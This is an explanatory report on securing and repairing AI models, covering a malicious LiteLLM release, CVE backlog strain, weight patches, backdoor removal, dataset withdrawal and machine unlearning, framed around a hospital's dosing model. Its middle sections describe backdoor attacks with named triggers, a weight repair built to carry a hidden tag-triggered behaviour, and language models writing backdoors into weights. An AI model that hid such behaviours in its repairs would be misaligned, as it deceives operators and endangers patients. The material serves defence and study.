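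The accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). NHS Digital (2026), which issued an alert about the attack, gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or almost three hours. An operator checking its records should use the longer period. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 to investigate.

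Operators that had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image, which pins its dependencies. Others got the malicious version because another package they installed depended on LiteLLM. They had to remove the package and replace every secret on the affected machines, since the attackers might already have their keys. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

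An entry in Python's database of flaws, PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2*, now covers the two versions, so scanners can find any remaining copies. The entry concerns a malicious package rather than a mistake in a legitimate one, and could be a precedent for listing backdoored models.

### More reports and fewer details

The system for reporting flaws came under heavy strain in 2026. NIST (2026), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in early 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST used to try to add severity scores and product names to every CVE. In 2025 it did this for nearly 42,000, more than in any earlier year. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVEs that year and forecasts of 50,000 to about 70,000 for 2026.

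On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every published software flaw (CVE) in its database. AlgeriaTech (2026) lists three groups that still get priority: flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the US government uses, and flaws in certain critical software. The rest stay in the database unscheduled, meaning NIST doesn't automatically add details to them. NIST also moved its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group, and it no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the submitting organisation has provided one.

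A less common AI library might fall outside all three groups. A scanner that depends on NIST's product names could then miss a flaw in it, and the operator might have only one severity score, possibly from the library's supplier. Operators can ask NIST by email to add the details. They can also use databases such as GitHub's, which list affected packages directly, but those need checking too, as the wrong name for PyTorch shows.

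AI is increasing the number of reports. CVE Program (2026) summarised a July 2026 forum on the subject, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said that they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many reports were duplicates or described flaws that didn't exist, and false ones had become harder to spot because AI wrote them so well. Participants also said that AI had sped up the development of working attacks. Their organisations often couldn't fix real flaws fast enough. The organisers treated their survey as a trial, and many of those who answered handle vulnerability reports for a living, so other workers may have noticed less change.

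Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued at the forum that people should not panic over the totals. CVE is a naming system, and the count grows partly because more organisations are reporting flaws that once went unrecorded. Only a small fraction of CVEs need urgent action. Robert Hansen, another speaker, added that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use. Both points are sound, but operators still have to work out which few flaws matter to them, and NIST now provides less of the information they need to do that.

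Chris Nims of the bank Capital One suggested skipping much of that sorting, because engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw can be exploited than fixing it. AI now writes many of the bank's fixes, and about 80% of those Nims discussed needed no changes by a person. People still review the fixes, which makes sense because the other 20% needed changes. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom warned that AI can find a real flaw and still recommend a weak fix.

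### Patching in a hurry

Faster patching carries risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies within days of each other. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. According to an earlier version of the story, Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also described organisations racing to patch flaws that AI tools had found, which can cause new faults. Former security officials gave a similar warning in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

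That doesn't mean AI caused the outages. The US government said it had no sign that they were connected or that attackers were responsible. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames the outages on decades of underinvestment and postponed maintenance. The two explanations are compatible, since a neglected system is more likely to break when someone updates it in a hurry.

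Another reason for operators to test updates is that a new version of the serving software may do arithmetic in a slightly different order, which can change a model's answers even though the weights are the same. The hospital group should therefore install an update on one server first, rerun its medical test questions as well as the usual software tests, and keep the old version ready in case something breaks.

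How long the group should test depends on the update. Waiting a day before installing routine releases would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM. But if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a day's delay could be worse than a short outage, so the group should install the fix as soon as the basic tests pass. It can sometimes reduce the danger during testing without changing any software. Refusing pickle files, for example, would have protected its test server from both PyTorch flaws.

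## Can a flaw in a model's weights be patched?

If the hospital group's model has learned a wrong dose for a children's medicine, someone has to change the model's weights or add something around them. Updating the serving software won't help. Small fixes of both kinds have worked well in tests, but it is much harder to show that a fix has removed the whole flaw and changed nothing else.

### Changing lines and changing weights

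A software patch changes particular lines of code, and a developer can find every part of the program that uses them. Patches still introduce mistakes, but developers know where to look for them.

Comparing two versions of a model shows exactly which weights changed, but not how the changes affect its behaviour. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra found a problem in the weights that made the model's reasoning loop, and changed 0.016% of the weights to fix it. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, tripled, although Astra was asked only to improve its mathematics.

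The second gain makes sense, because a model stuck in a loop can't finish any kind of task. But it also shows how widely the effects of a tiny edit can spread, and another edit's side effects might be harmful. AI may eventually help predict them. Takehi and colleagues also report that Astra looked at the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and correctly worked out that it had learned Breakout. A model like the hospital group's has several hundred thousand times as many weights, and nobody can yet list everything an edit to it will affect.

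### Seven kinds of fix

The table lists the main options, starting with those furthest from the weights.

| Fix | What the supplier ships | Who can apply it | How to undo it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | A rule or a small classifier | Any operator | Switch it off | Harmless requests that look like bad ones |
| System prompt | A few sentences | Any operator | Delete them | How well the model follows its other instructions |
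| Learned prefix | A few megabytes | An operator with the weights | Remove the file | General ability and earlier prefixes |
| Adapter | Often tens of megabytes | An operator with the exact base model | Unload it, unless someone has merged it into the weights | Any behaviour, since it acts inside the model |
| Direct weight edit | A list of new values | An operator with the exact weights | Restore the old values | Anything that uses those weights |
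| Further fine-tuning | New weights or an adapter | Anyone with the weights, examples and suitable computers | Go back to the old file | Skills that the new examples don't cover |
| Retraining | A new model | Usually only the maker | Go back to the old model | Anything that depends on the old model's habits |

The hospital group could add an output filter the same day. The filter would look for the medicine's name and replace any dose in the answer with the one in the group's guidelines. This would work for the hosted model too. But the filter would miss any brand name not on its list, and a broader filter might block correct answers about other medicines.

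A system prompt is written instructions the model receives before every conversation. The group could put the correct dose there. This is also quick and easy to undo, but the model may not always follow the instruction.

The other fixes change the model itself, so they may correct the cause of the flaw, but an operator that only rents the model cannot use most of them. Quantisation can also undo direct edits and fine-tuning. In the 4-bit format described earlier, a weight of 0.057 with a scale of 0.02 gets the code 3. If the medical vendor's fix raises that weight to 0.063, it still gets the code 3, so this part of the fix is missing from the volunteer's copy. The hospital group therefore has to test the quantised copy, even if the fix passed the vendor's own tests.

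Retraining gives the maker the most freedom, including the chance to leave out bad data. It is also the slowest and most expensive fix, and everyone who made a derivative has to repeat their work on the new model. Removing the effects of data from an existing model, called unlearning, is a separate problem.

### A learned prefix

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tests a patch that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 2 7B. The patch consists of 50 more such lists, which don't correspond to real words, and the serving software puts them in front of every input. Together they contain about 205,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the number of weights in the model. The patch file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model.

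The supplier trains the prefix with the help of a safer model.

1. It starts with the lists of numbers for a short written instruction to give safe responses. In tests on toxic language, this worked much better than starting with random numbers.
2. It collects the safer model's answers to a set of prompts. It then adjusts the prefix, and nothing else, until the flawed model tends to give similar answers.
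3. It pairs each safe answer with an unsafe answer that the flawed model gave to the same prompt, and adjusts the prefix again to make the model prefer the safe one.

The third step uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair it tries to increase

margin = log(*P*₊(safe) / *P*(safe)) − log(*P*₊(unsafe) / *P*(unsafe))

where *P* is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and *P*₊ is the probability with the prefix. If the prefix doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the margin is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. With the second step alone, the model stayed almost as toxic as before. With the third step alone, its writing became much less fluent.

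To make the prefix, the supplier needs the flawed model's weights, but it needs only the text of the safer model's answers. The safer model can come from another company. A supplier might send customers a prefix instead of the safer model if that model is too large to distribute quickly or the supplier has no right to share it.

Arif and colleagues tested prefixes for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. The table shows how often the bad behaviour occurred in each model. The "Instruction" column gives the result of a one-sentence written prompt, such as a request for safe responses.

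| Behaviour | Model | Original | Instruction | Prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic reply in 25 | Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| | Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Sentences with gendered words | Llama 2 7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna 7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vicuna 13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
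| Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Gemma 2 9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

These are large improvements for such a small file, but the models are small and old. Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and the others from 2024. Newer models follow instructions better, so a good system prompt would probably help more today than it did in the table. For the tests on harmful requests, the researchers also fine-tuned the models beforehand to be more compliant, so the prefix was repairing a weakness they had created.

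Some of the bias results look better than they are. A second measure compares the probabilities a model gives to male and female words, and ranges from 0 when they are balanced to 1 when all the probability goes to one gender. For Vicuna 13B, it only fell from 0.45 to 0.43, so the model still leaned towards one gender almost as much as before, even though it had stopped using gendered words. Two published examples from Vicuna 7B used prompts about a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting. With the prefix, the model continued both with nearly the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travel, and mentioned neither interest.

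The toxicity prefix's effect on general ability varied by model. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.6 points for Llama 2 and 0.1 for Llama 3, but by 5.4 for Aya 23. In a separate breakdown by subject, Aya 23's score in computer security fell from 66% to 52%.

For toxic language, Arif and colleagues also compared the prefix with an adapter of 40 million weights. The adapter reduced toxicity by 73% and the prefix by 69%, but the adapter made the model 24% slower, while the prefix made it 2.5% slower.

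Prefixes interfere with each other, whereas a software supplier can fix a second flaw without undoing the first fix. With the toxicity prefix alone, Llama 2 gave at least one toxic reply to 43% of the prompts in this experiment. Averaging that prefix with one for gender bias raised the figure to 100%, the same as with no patch. Training a second prefix to work behind the first instead raised it to 83%. The smallest increase, to 58%, came from training one prefix on toxicity and then on gender bias, with some of the toxicity examples repeated in the second round.

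The results were worse with a third prefix for harmful requests. The toxic rate was 85% or more whichever way the researchers combined the fixes. These results don't support the paper's claim, in its comparison with other methods, that the prefixes are composable. A supplier would have to train and test each combination, and an operator shouldn't put together its own from separate files.

### Removing a backdoor

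A backdoor is harder to patch than a general tendency to misbehave, because the defender may not know the trigger. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, present a method that starts from one report of a failure. The defender needs the following:

- the model's weights
- the prompt that caused the failure, and the model's unsafe response
- 300 clean examples, half of them harmful requests and half ordinary ones

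The defender doesn't need the poisoned data, and doesn't have to know whether a backdoor caused the failure. The method first looks for the trigger in the reported prompt. For each token *i*, it calculates

*S*ᵢ = size of the gradient of −log *P*(response | prompt) with respect to token *i*

The gradient measures how much a small change to a token would affect the probability of the unsafe response. Trigger tokens usually have a strong effect, so the method divides the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. In tests, 81% to 91% of the tokens it picked belonged to the trigger.

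Next, the method inserts the suspected trigger at random places in the harmful requests and fine-tunes the model to refuse them, both with and without the trigger. The quantity it tries to reduce is

loss = (failure to refuse) + (change on harmful requests without the trigger) + (change on ordinary requests)

The last two terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour when the trigger is absent. Without them, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell to 49%, no better than chance.

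Gao and colleagues tested the method on three models from 2024, with 7 or 8 billion weights each. They planted backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They used five attacks: BadNets, which adds a trigger to training examples; a composite attack, which needs several triggers at once; POLISHED; Sleeper Agents; and a universal jailbreak backdoor. In four of the five, the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2026".

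The researchers compared Patcher with ten other methods. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success for some of them on Llama 3.1 8B, across five attacks and four ordinary tasks.

| Method | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| No patch | 91–99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the reported case | 78–99% |
| Arif and colleagues' prefix | 20–98% |
| ROME, a direct weight edit | 91–97% |
| MEND, another direct weight edit | 91–99% |
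| Mudjacking, an earlier backdoor patch | 10–97% |
| Patcher | 0–5% |

Patcher reduced accuracy on the ordinary tasks by 1 to 5 percentage points, with an average of about 2. A hospital might accept that loss to remove a backdoor, but it would want to know which answers got worse.

The prefix left attack success at 90% or more in 17 of the 20 combinations of attack and task. One likely reason is that general safety training doesn't affect a trigger it never includes. When Gao and colleagues removed the triggered examples from Patcher's own training data, attack success stayed between 88% and 96%. ROME and MEND are designed to correct individual facts, so they might be better at correcting a wrong dose than at removing a backdoor that makes a model comply with every kind of harmful request.

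Patcher has several limits. It can remove only a trigger that appears in a reported prompt, so a second backdoor remains until someone reports a prompt that triggers it. It was tested only against attackers who could poison the fine-tuning data but couldn't control the training or edit the weights directly. Other AI models judged whether responses were unsafe, and no people checked those judgments. Patcher also assumes that refusing is the right response. This makes sense for a request for help building a weapon, but a nurse who asks for the dose of a children's medicine needs the correct answer.

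### What zero failures can show

After any of these fixes, the hospital group would test the model again. Suppose the patched model would still give a wrong dose for a share *p* of all the questions that staff might ask about the medicine. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If this chance is below 5%, a model with that failure rate would probably have failed at least one test. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

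*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

So if the model passes all *n* tests, the group can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong answers this would allow in 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 320 | 0.93% | 93 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Arif and colleagues used 320 harmful requests, so their result of 0% is consistent with a true rate of almost 1%. The hospital group would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above one wrong dose in 10,000 answers. A program could compare the doses, but someone would have to write a wide enough range of questions.

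The group should also run the tests on the old model. If that model gave a wrong dose 2% of the time, it would have a 13% chance of passing 100 tests without a fix (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The most useful tests are therefore ones that the old model often failed.

The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions staff will ask. Ten rewordings of the same question are not ten independent tests. The result also doesn't apply to kinds of questions the test left out. If every test question used the medicine's generic name, the group would have learned nothing about questions that use a brand name.

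### Testing around the flaw

A good test also covers questions that are close to the original failure. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built one for jailbreaks. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open-weight models had given a useful answer to a harmful request. For each case, their method generates 29 related prompts:

- 19 harmful variants, such as rewordings, translations and misspelt versions
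- 5 harmless requests with the same structure
- 5 harmless requests that use the same alarming words

A precise fix makes the model refuse the original request and its 19 variants but still answer the 10 harmless requests. The fix is too narrow if the patched model answers some of the variants, and too broad if it refuses the harmless requests.

Canesse and colleagues tried four methods of activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it runs but not its stored weights. In some cases the MMLU score hardly changed, but the patched model refused far more of the harmless related prompts. A supplier who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the patch had almost no side effects. The experiment didn't include weight edits, which might do better or worse, but the same test would work for them.

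The hospital group could build a similar set for its wrong dose. It would ask about the medicine by generic and brand name, for children of different weights, with spelling mistakes and in the languages its staff use. It would also ask about the adult dose and similar medicines, because those answers should stay the same. The group could reuse most of these questions for each new version of the model.

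### A useful repair that did something else

All these tests look for failures that someone has thought of, so they can miss others, as Mendoza-Smith (2026) showed in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*. Mendoza-Smith took Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which changed 130,188 weights, and made another version that changes only those same weights. This version improves the model's mathematics about as much, but also makes the model write a harmless marker phrase whenever the prompt ends with a particular tag.

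| Test | Original model | Astra's repair | Repair with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MATH-500 | 7.7% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| Marker in answers to MATH-500 problems, without the tag | – | – | 0 of 2,000 |
| Marker on IFEval prompts, without the tag | – | 0 of 283 | 0 of 283 |
| Marker on IFEval prompts, with the tag | – | 0 of 283 | 268 of 283 |

Someone who asked for better mathematics and tested for it would have seen a large gain and no sign of the marker. By the formula above, 2,000 answers without the marker would put its rate below 0.15%, but the answers came from four attempts at each of 500 problems, so a more cautious limit is 0.6%. That limit may well be correct for ordinary mathematics problems, but the marker appeared in 94.7% of responses when the tag was present.

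A tester might have found the behaviour by luck, since tags that only resembled the real one set off the marker in 17 of 284 cases on a different set of prompts. But a tester with no reason to suspect a tag probably wouldn't try one.

The experiment tested only one small model, one repair and one harmless phrase. Mendoza-Smith doesn't claim that such patches are common or impossible to detect. He or she also didn't test whether an AI model would add a hidden behaviour to a repair on its own. The paper cites other work from November 2026 in which language models wrote backdoors directly into weights, so a malicious editor might not need much expertise.

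The result undermines two natural reasons for trusting a weight patch, that it changes very few weights and that it clearly works, because both were true of the version with the marker. A reviewer could read a software patch of similar size and ask why it checked for a strange tag, but a reviewer of the weight patch would see only 130,188 new numbers.

### Records for weight patches

Operators therefore need to know where a weight patch came from, just as they do for a whole model. A supplier could publish a signed record with each patch, containing:

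- the hash of the exact model that the patch is for, and the hash of the patched result
- the person, company or AI model that made the patch, with the version of any AI model
- the instructions, training examples and settings used to make it
- the tests run before and after, including tests for side effects

The hashes would stop someone from swapping Astra's repair for the version with the marker. The rest of the record would help if the patch's maker was careless or dishonest. Other people could rerun the tests, add their own, and try to repeat the work, although an AI editor might not choose exactly the same numbers twice.

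The hospital group's inventory should list the patch as a separate component, with the unpatched model as a parent of the patched one. If the vendor later discovers that an intruder had access to the system that produced its patches, the group can use the inventory to find every model that contains one of those patches. It can restore the earlier weights if it has kept them, and rely on its output filter to catch the wrong dose until a new patch arrives.

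## What can be done when training data turns out to be bad?

Suppose the medical vendor's records confirm that version 2 of its model was trained on the poisoned forum page. Deleting the page from the dataset takes seconds and protects the vendor's next model, but version 2 and the hospital group's 4-bit copy still need to be repaired.

### How LAION-5B was withdrawn and cleaned

The nonprofit LAION has repaired its dataset LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion image addresses and captions. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the list contained links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had confirmed 1,008 links that still worked. LAION immediately withdrew the dataset and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

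LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from the news agency Bloomberg, one day before the report came out. Someone who finds a software flaw would normally give the supplier more notice. More notice would have let LAION withdraw the list sooner, but LAION still couldn't have recalled the copies people already had.

LAION removed the links by comparing hashes, without opening any of them. It had already hashed the original images in early 2023 because of the research on lapsed web domains. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008, and thinks most of the others were dead links.

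The cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion entries. One version also leaves out about 65 million links that an automatic filter and suspicious keywords had marked as probably unsafe, and a stricter version leaves out 176 million. Because of these extra removals, anyone with an old copy can delete every entry that is missing from the new list without learning which ones were illegal. A list of only the 2,236 bad links would have been a directory of abuse material. The method catches only material that the organisations knew about by July 2024.

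LAION had no control over copies people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. The Observatory wanted people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them, according to Fortune (2023). Eight months later, LAION was still urging laboratories to switch to the new list.

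Cleaning the list also did not change the models already trained on it. The Decoder reports that the Observatory wanted people to stop distributing image generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which were particularly likely to produce abuse images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements when the cleaned list appeared, but wanted the tainted models withdrawn next. That week the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

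### An earlier withdrawal

Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, in April 2019 after critics objected to how its creators had gathered the pictures. Two years later, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that the original was still available from two public archives. Five derived datasets still contained its images, and twenty code repositories offered models trained on it.

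They also read a fifth of the papers that cited the dataset or something derived from it, and found 54 uses in papers published in 2020. That suggests about 270 uses in total that year, most of them through derivatives. Microsoft may have contributed by never telling people to stop using the dataset. It explained to the press that "the research challenge is over".

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using it in December 2022, compared with the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues originally identified. But the study searched by the dataset's name, so it would have missed projects using derivatives under other names.

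### What it means to remove data from a model

The most reliable fix is to train the model again without the bad data. If the forum page was in the vendor's own fine-tuning data, this may be affordable, because the vendor can repeat only the fine-tuning on the same base model. If the page was in the base model's data, the AI company has to retrain the base model from scratch. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

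Machine unlearning is the search for something cheaper. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give the standard that an exact method must meet. If *D* is the full training data and *F* is the part to remove, then

distribution of Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) = distribution of Train(*D* without *F*)

The standard compares distributions because training is partly random and has no single correct output. An exact method has to produce each possible model with the same probability as training without *F* would. Nobody can check this by examining one finished model, so the evidence has to come from the procedure that made it.

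Approximate unlearning allows some difference. In one common version, for any property a model might have,

P(unlearned model has it) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(retrained model has it) + *δ*

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose *ε* is 0.1, *δ* is 0.001, and 1% of retrained models would give a wrong dose. Then at most about 1.2% of unlearned models would. Many methods for large models come with no proven values of *ε* and *δ* at all.

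Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that researchers now use "unlearning" for almost anything that stops a model from giving certain answers, including filters and training it to refuse. Many tests also treat these methods as unlearning, because they count a missing answer as a success. A medical model retrained without the forum page should still give the correct dose, because other pages contain it. A model that refused every question about the medicine would score very well on such a test, even though it would behave very differently from the retrained model.

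### Splitting the training in advance

A supplier can reduce the computation needed for exact removal by preparing before training. One method for doing this is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, from Bourtoule and colleagues.

1. The supplier divides the data into *S* parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share nothing.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice.
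4. In use, all the models answer and the majority wins.
5. If a document turns out to be bad, the supplier retrains only the model for that document's shard, starting from the weights it saved before adding the document's slice.

Leaving slices aside, if *K* bad documents are scattered at random among *N*, the supplier can expect to retrain on

*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*) − *K* documents

Suppose the vendor has a million documents in 20 shards, and training all 20 models takes 20 days.

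| Bad documents | Documents to train on again | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 day |
| 10 | 401,000 | 8 days |
| 60 | 954,000 | 19 days |
| 250 | 999,700 | 20 days |

With 50 slices per shard, the repair for a single document would take about 16 hours on average instead of a day. But the savings are almost gone by 60 documents, or three per shard, and Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the method stops helping at that point. An attacker who plants 250 documents, which was enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, would force the vendor to retrain everything.

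The vendor could do better by keeping all the pages from one website in the same shard. If all 250 documents came from the parents' forum, the repair would take a day, and until then the other 19 models would probably outvote the poisoned one. This wouldn't help against an attacker who used many websites.

Splitting the data also makes each model weaker. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, removing data was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from an already trained model greatly reduced the accuracy loss, so the method would suit a company that only fine-tunes.

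All these models sorted inputs into categories. With a language model, the vendor could average the shards' predictions for each next word, but it would then have to run 20 models for every answer. That would probably cost more over a year than occasionally retraining the whole model.

### Testing approximate unlearning on poisoned data

Most suppliers have already trained their models in the ordinary way, so without full retraining they are left with approximate methods. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They poisoned the training data in four ways:

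- to lower the model's accuracy in general
- to make it mislabel particular pictures
- to make it misjudge film reviews that contained a trigger word
- to leave a harmless trace that they could look for afterwards

Each method was then given the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. A real supplier would seldom have a complete list.

None of the methods removed every kind of poison. The table shows some results for the first kind, with 750 poisoned pictures among 50,000.

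| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| More training on the clean data | 87.7% |
| More training on the clean data, last layers only | 71.2% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the bad examples | 10.0% |

There were ten kinds of picture, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. More training on clean data worked fairly well here, but it usually failed against the poison aimed at particular pictures. Gradient ascent reduced that poison in the image classifier but not the trigger-word poison in GPT-2. A supplier therefore can't choose a method just because it worked on another model or attack.

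The harmless trace was random noise *ξ* of size *σ*, added to some of the training examples. After unlearning, the researchers calculated

trace = (*g* · *ξ*) / (*σ* × |*g*|)

where *g* is the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as the example changes. For a model that never saw the noise, the trace averages zero. By a standard membership test, most of the methods seemed to have worked. The trace showed that none had completely removed the examples, so an auditor who used only the standard test would have passed models that still carried the poison's influence.

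Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than clean ones, so undoing them takes more steps. They also move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't move them back. The researchers checked both ideas only on much simpler models.

Newer results are somewhat better but don't overturn this. *MUBox* (2025) found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used gradient ascent on poisoned text-summarisation models and undid nearly 85% of the damage, compared with 100% for retraining. There was little reason to prefer unlearning at that scale, because finding and unlearning the bad examples took 28 minutes, while retraining took 18. The method should save time on larger models, where each retraining takes hours. *The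 Unseen Threat* (2026) found that, even without poisoning, unlearned models recognised slightly altered copies of the deleted examples more often than retrained models did.

All of this assumes that the supplier knows which examples are bad. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get much worse when the supplier has identified less than 80% of them. For the 250 planted documents, that threshold would be 200. Retraining doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the new model learns from any bad examples the supplier missed, but it might still be enough. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so a developer who found 150 of the 250 and retrained without them would probably have removed it.

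### When forgotten material comes back

After unlearning, a model may still retain information it seems to have forgotten. Researchers test for this by training the model a little more and questioning it again. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the deleted material, and concludes that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it.

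A method that makes a model forget training data may score well at first but do worse once the model is fine-tuned on that data again. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method for making a model forget invented authors. In one test on a model with 3 billion weights, it scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, and the next best of eight methods scored 0.83. Both methods did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the deleted biographies.

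An operator is unlikely to fine-tune on the deleted material itself, but other text may also restore the old behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Hu and colleagues that small amounts of harmless, loosely related text can do this. The hospital group might accidentally bring back the wrong dose if it fine-tuned a repaired model on its own clinical notes.

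Quantisation can have the same effect without any training. Like a small weight edit, unlearning that tries to preserve a model's other abilities can disappear when the weights are rounded to 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B. The 8-bit copies stayed close to the full-precision model, but the 4-bit copies were much worse. Gradient ascent was an exception because it had changed the weights enough to survive the rounding, but such methods also make the model much less useful.

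Several 2026 methods hold up better.

| Method | After 4-bit quantisation | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *RepSelect* (2026) | Almost nothing returned | Almost nothing returned with harmless text; fine-tuning on closely related material was the strongest attack |
| *KUDA* (2026) | No consistent return, but the model became somewhat less useful | – |
| *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) | Mixed | – |

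The last of these presents its results as a success. They were for a collection of books, but for news articles the score for remembered facts rose from 19.4 to 28.8 after quantisation, an increase of almost half. RepSelect's results come from a test of dangerous biological knowledge, where the aim is to remove an ability, not to undo the effect of particular documents. They are encouraging on the problem of the wrong dose, but they don't show that the method would remove a planted backdoor.

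Unlearning can also remove too much. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* points out that the usual tests check whether a model has kept knowledge far from the deleted subject, so the vendor would need to test the model with closely related questions, as for any other patch.

### When only the supplier has the data

The hospital group can't retrain the model or make it unlearn anything, because it has neither the forum page nor the rest of the training data. If the vendor confirms that it trained on the page, the group also needs to know what the vendor did about it. If the vendor says it has "unlearned" the page, the group should ask what the vendor compared the result with, as Yoon and colleagues recommend for every such claim. A comparison with a model retrained without the page is evidence of removal, but a test showing that the model no longer gives the wrong dose is evidence only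 of changed behaviour.

Changing a model's behaviour may be enough if the model is hosted, since the supplier controls the weights and can keep a filter in front of them. It is less reassuring for a model that people download, because the filter may not come with the weights and anyone can quantise or fine-tune them. The group should therefore repeat its tests of the 4-bit copy whenever it fine-tunes the model.

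An older version may be the best temporary replacement. If the vendor collected all the data for version 1 before 3 March, when the attacker changed the forum page, version 1 was not trained on the false doses, and no unlearning method could remove their influence more completely. The group would have to check that version 1 has no worse flaws. For the hosted model, the group can go back only if the supplier still offers the earlier version. If no clean version exists, the group may have to stop using the model for children's doses until the vendor retrains it.

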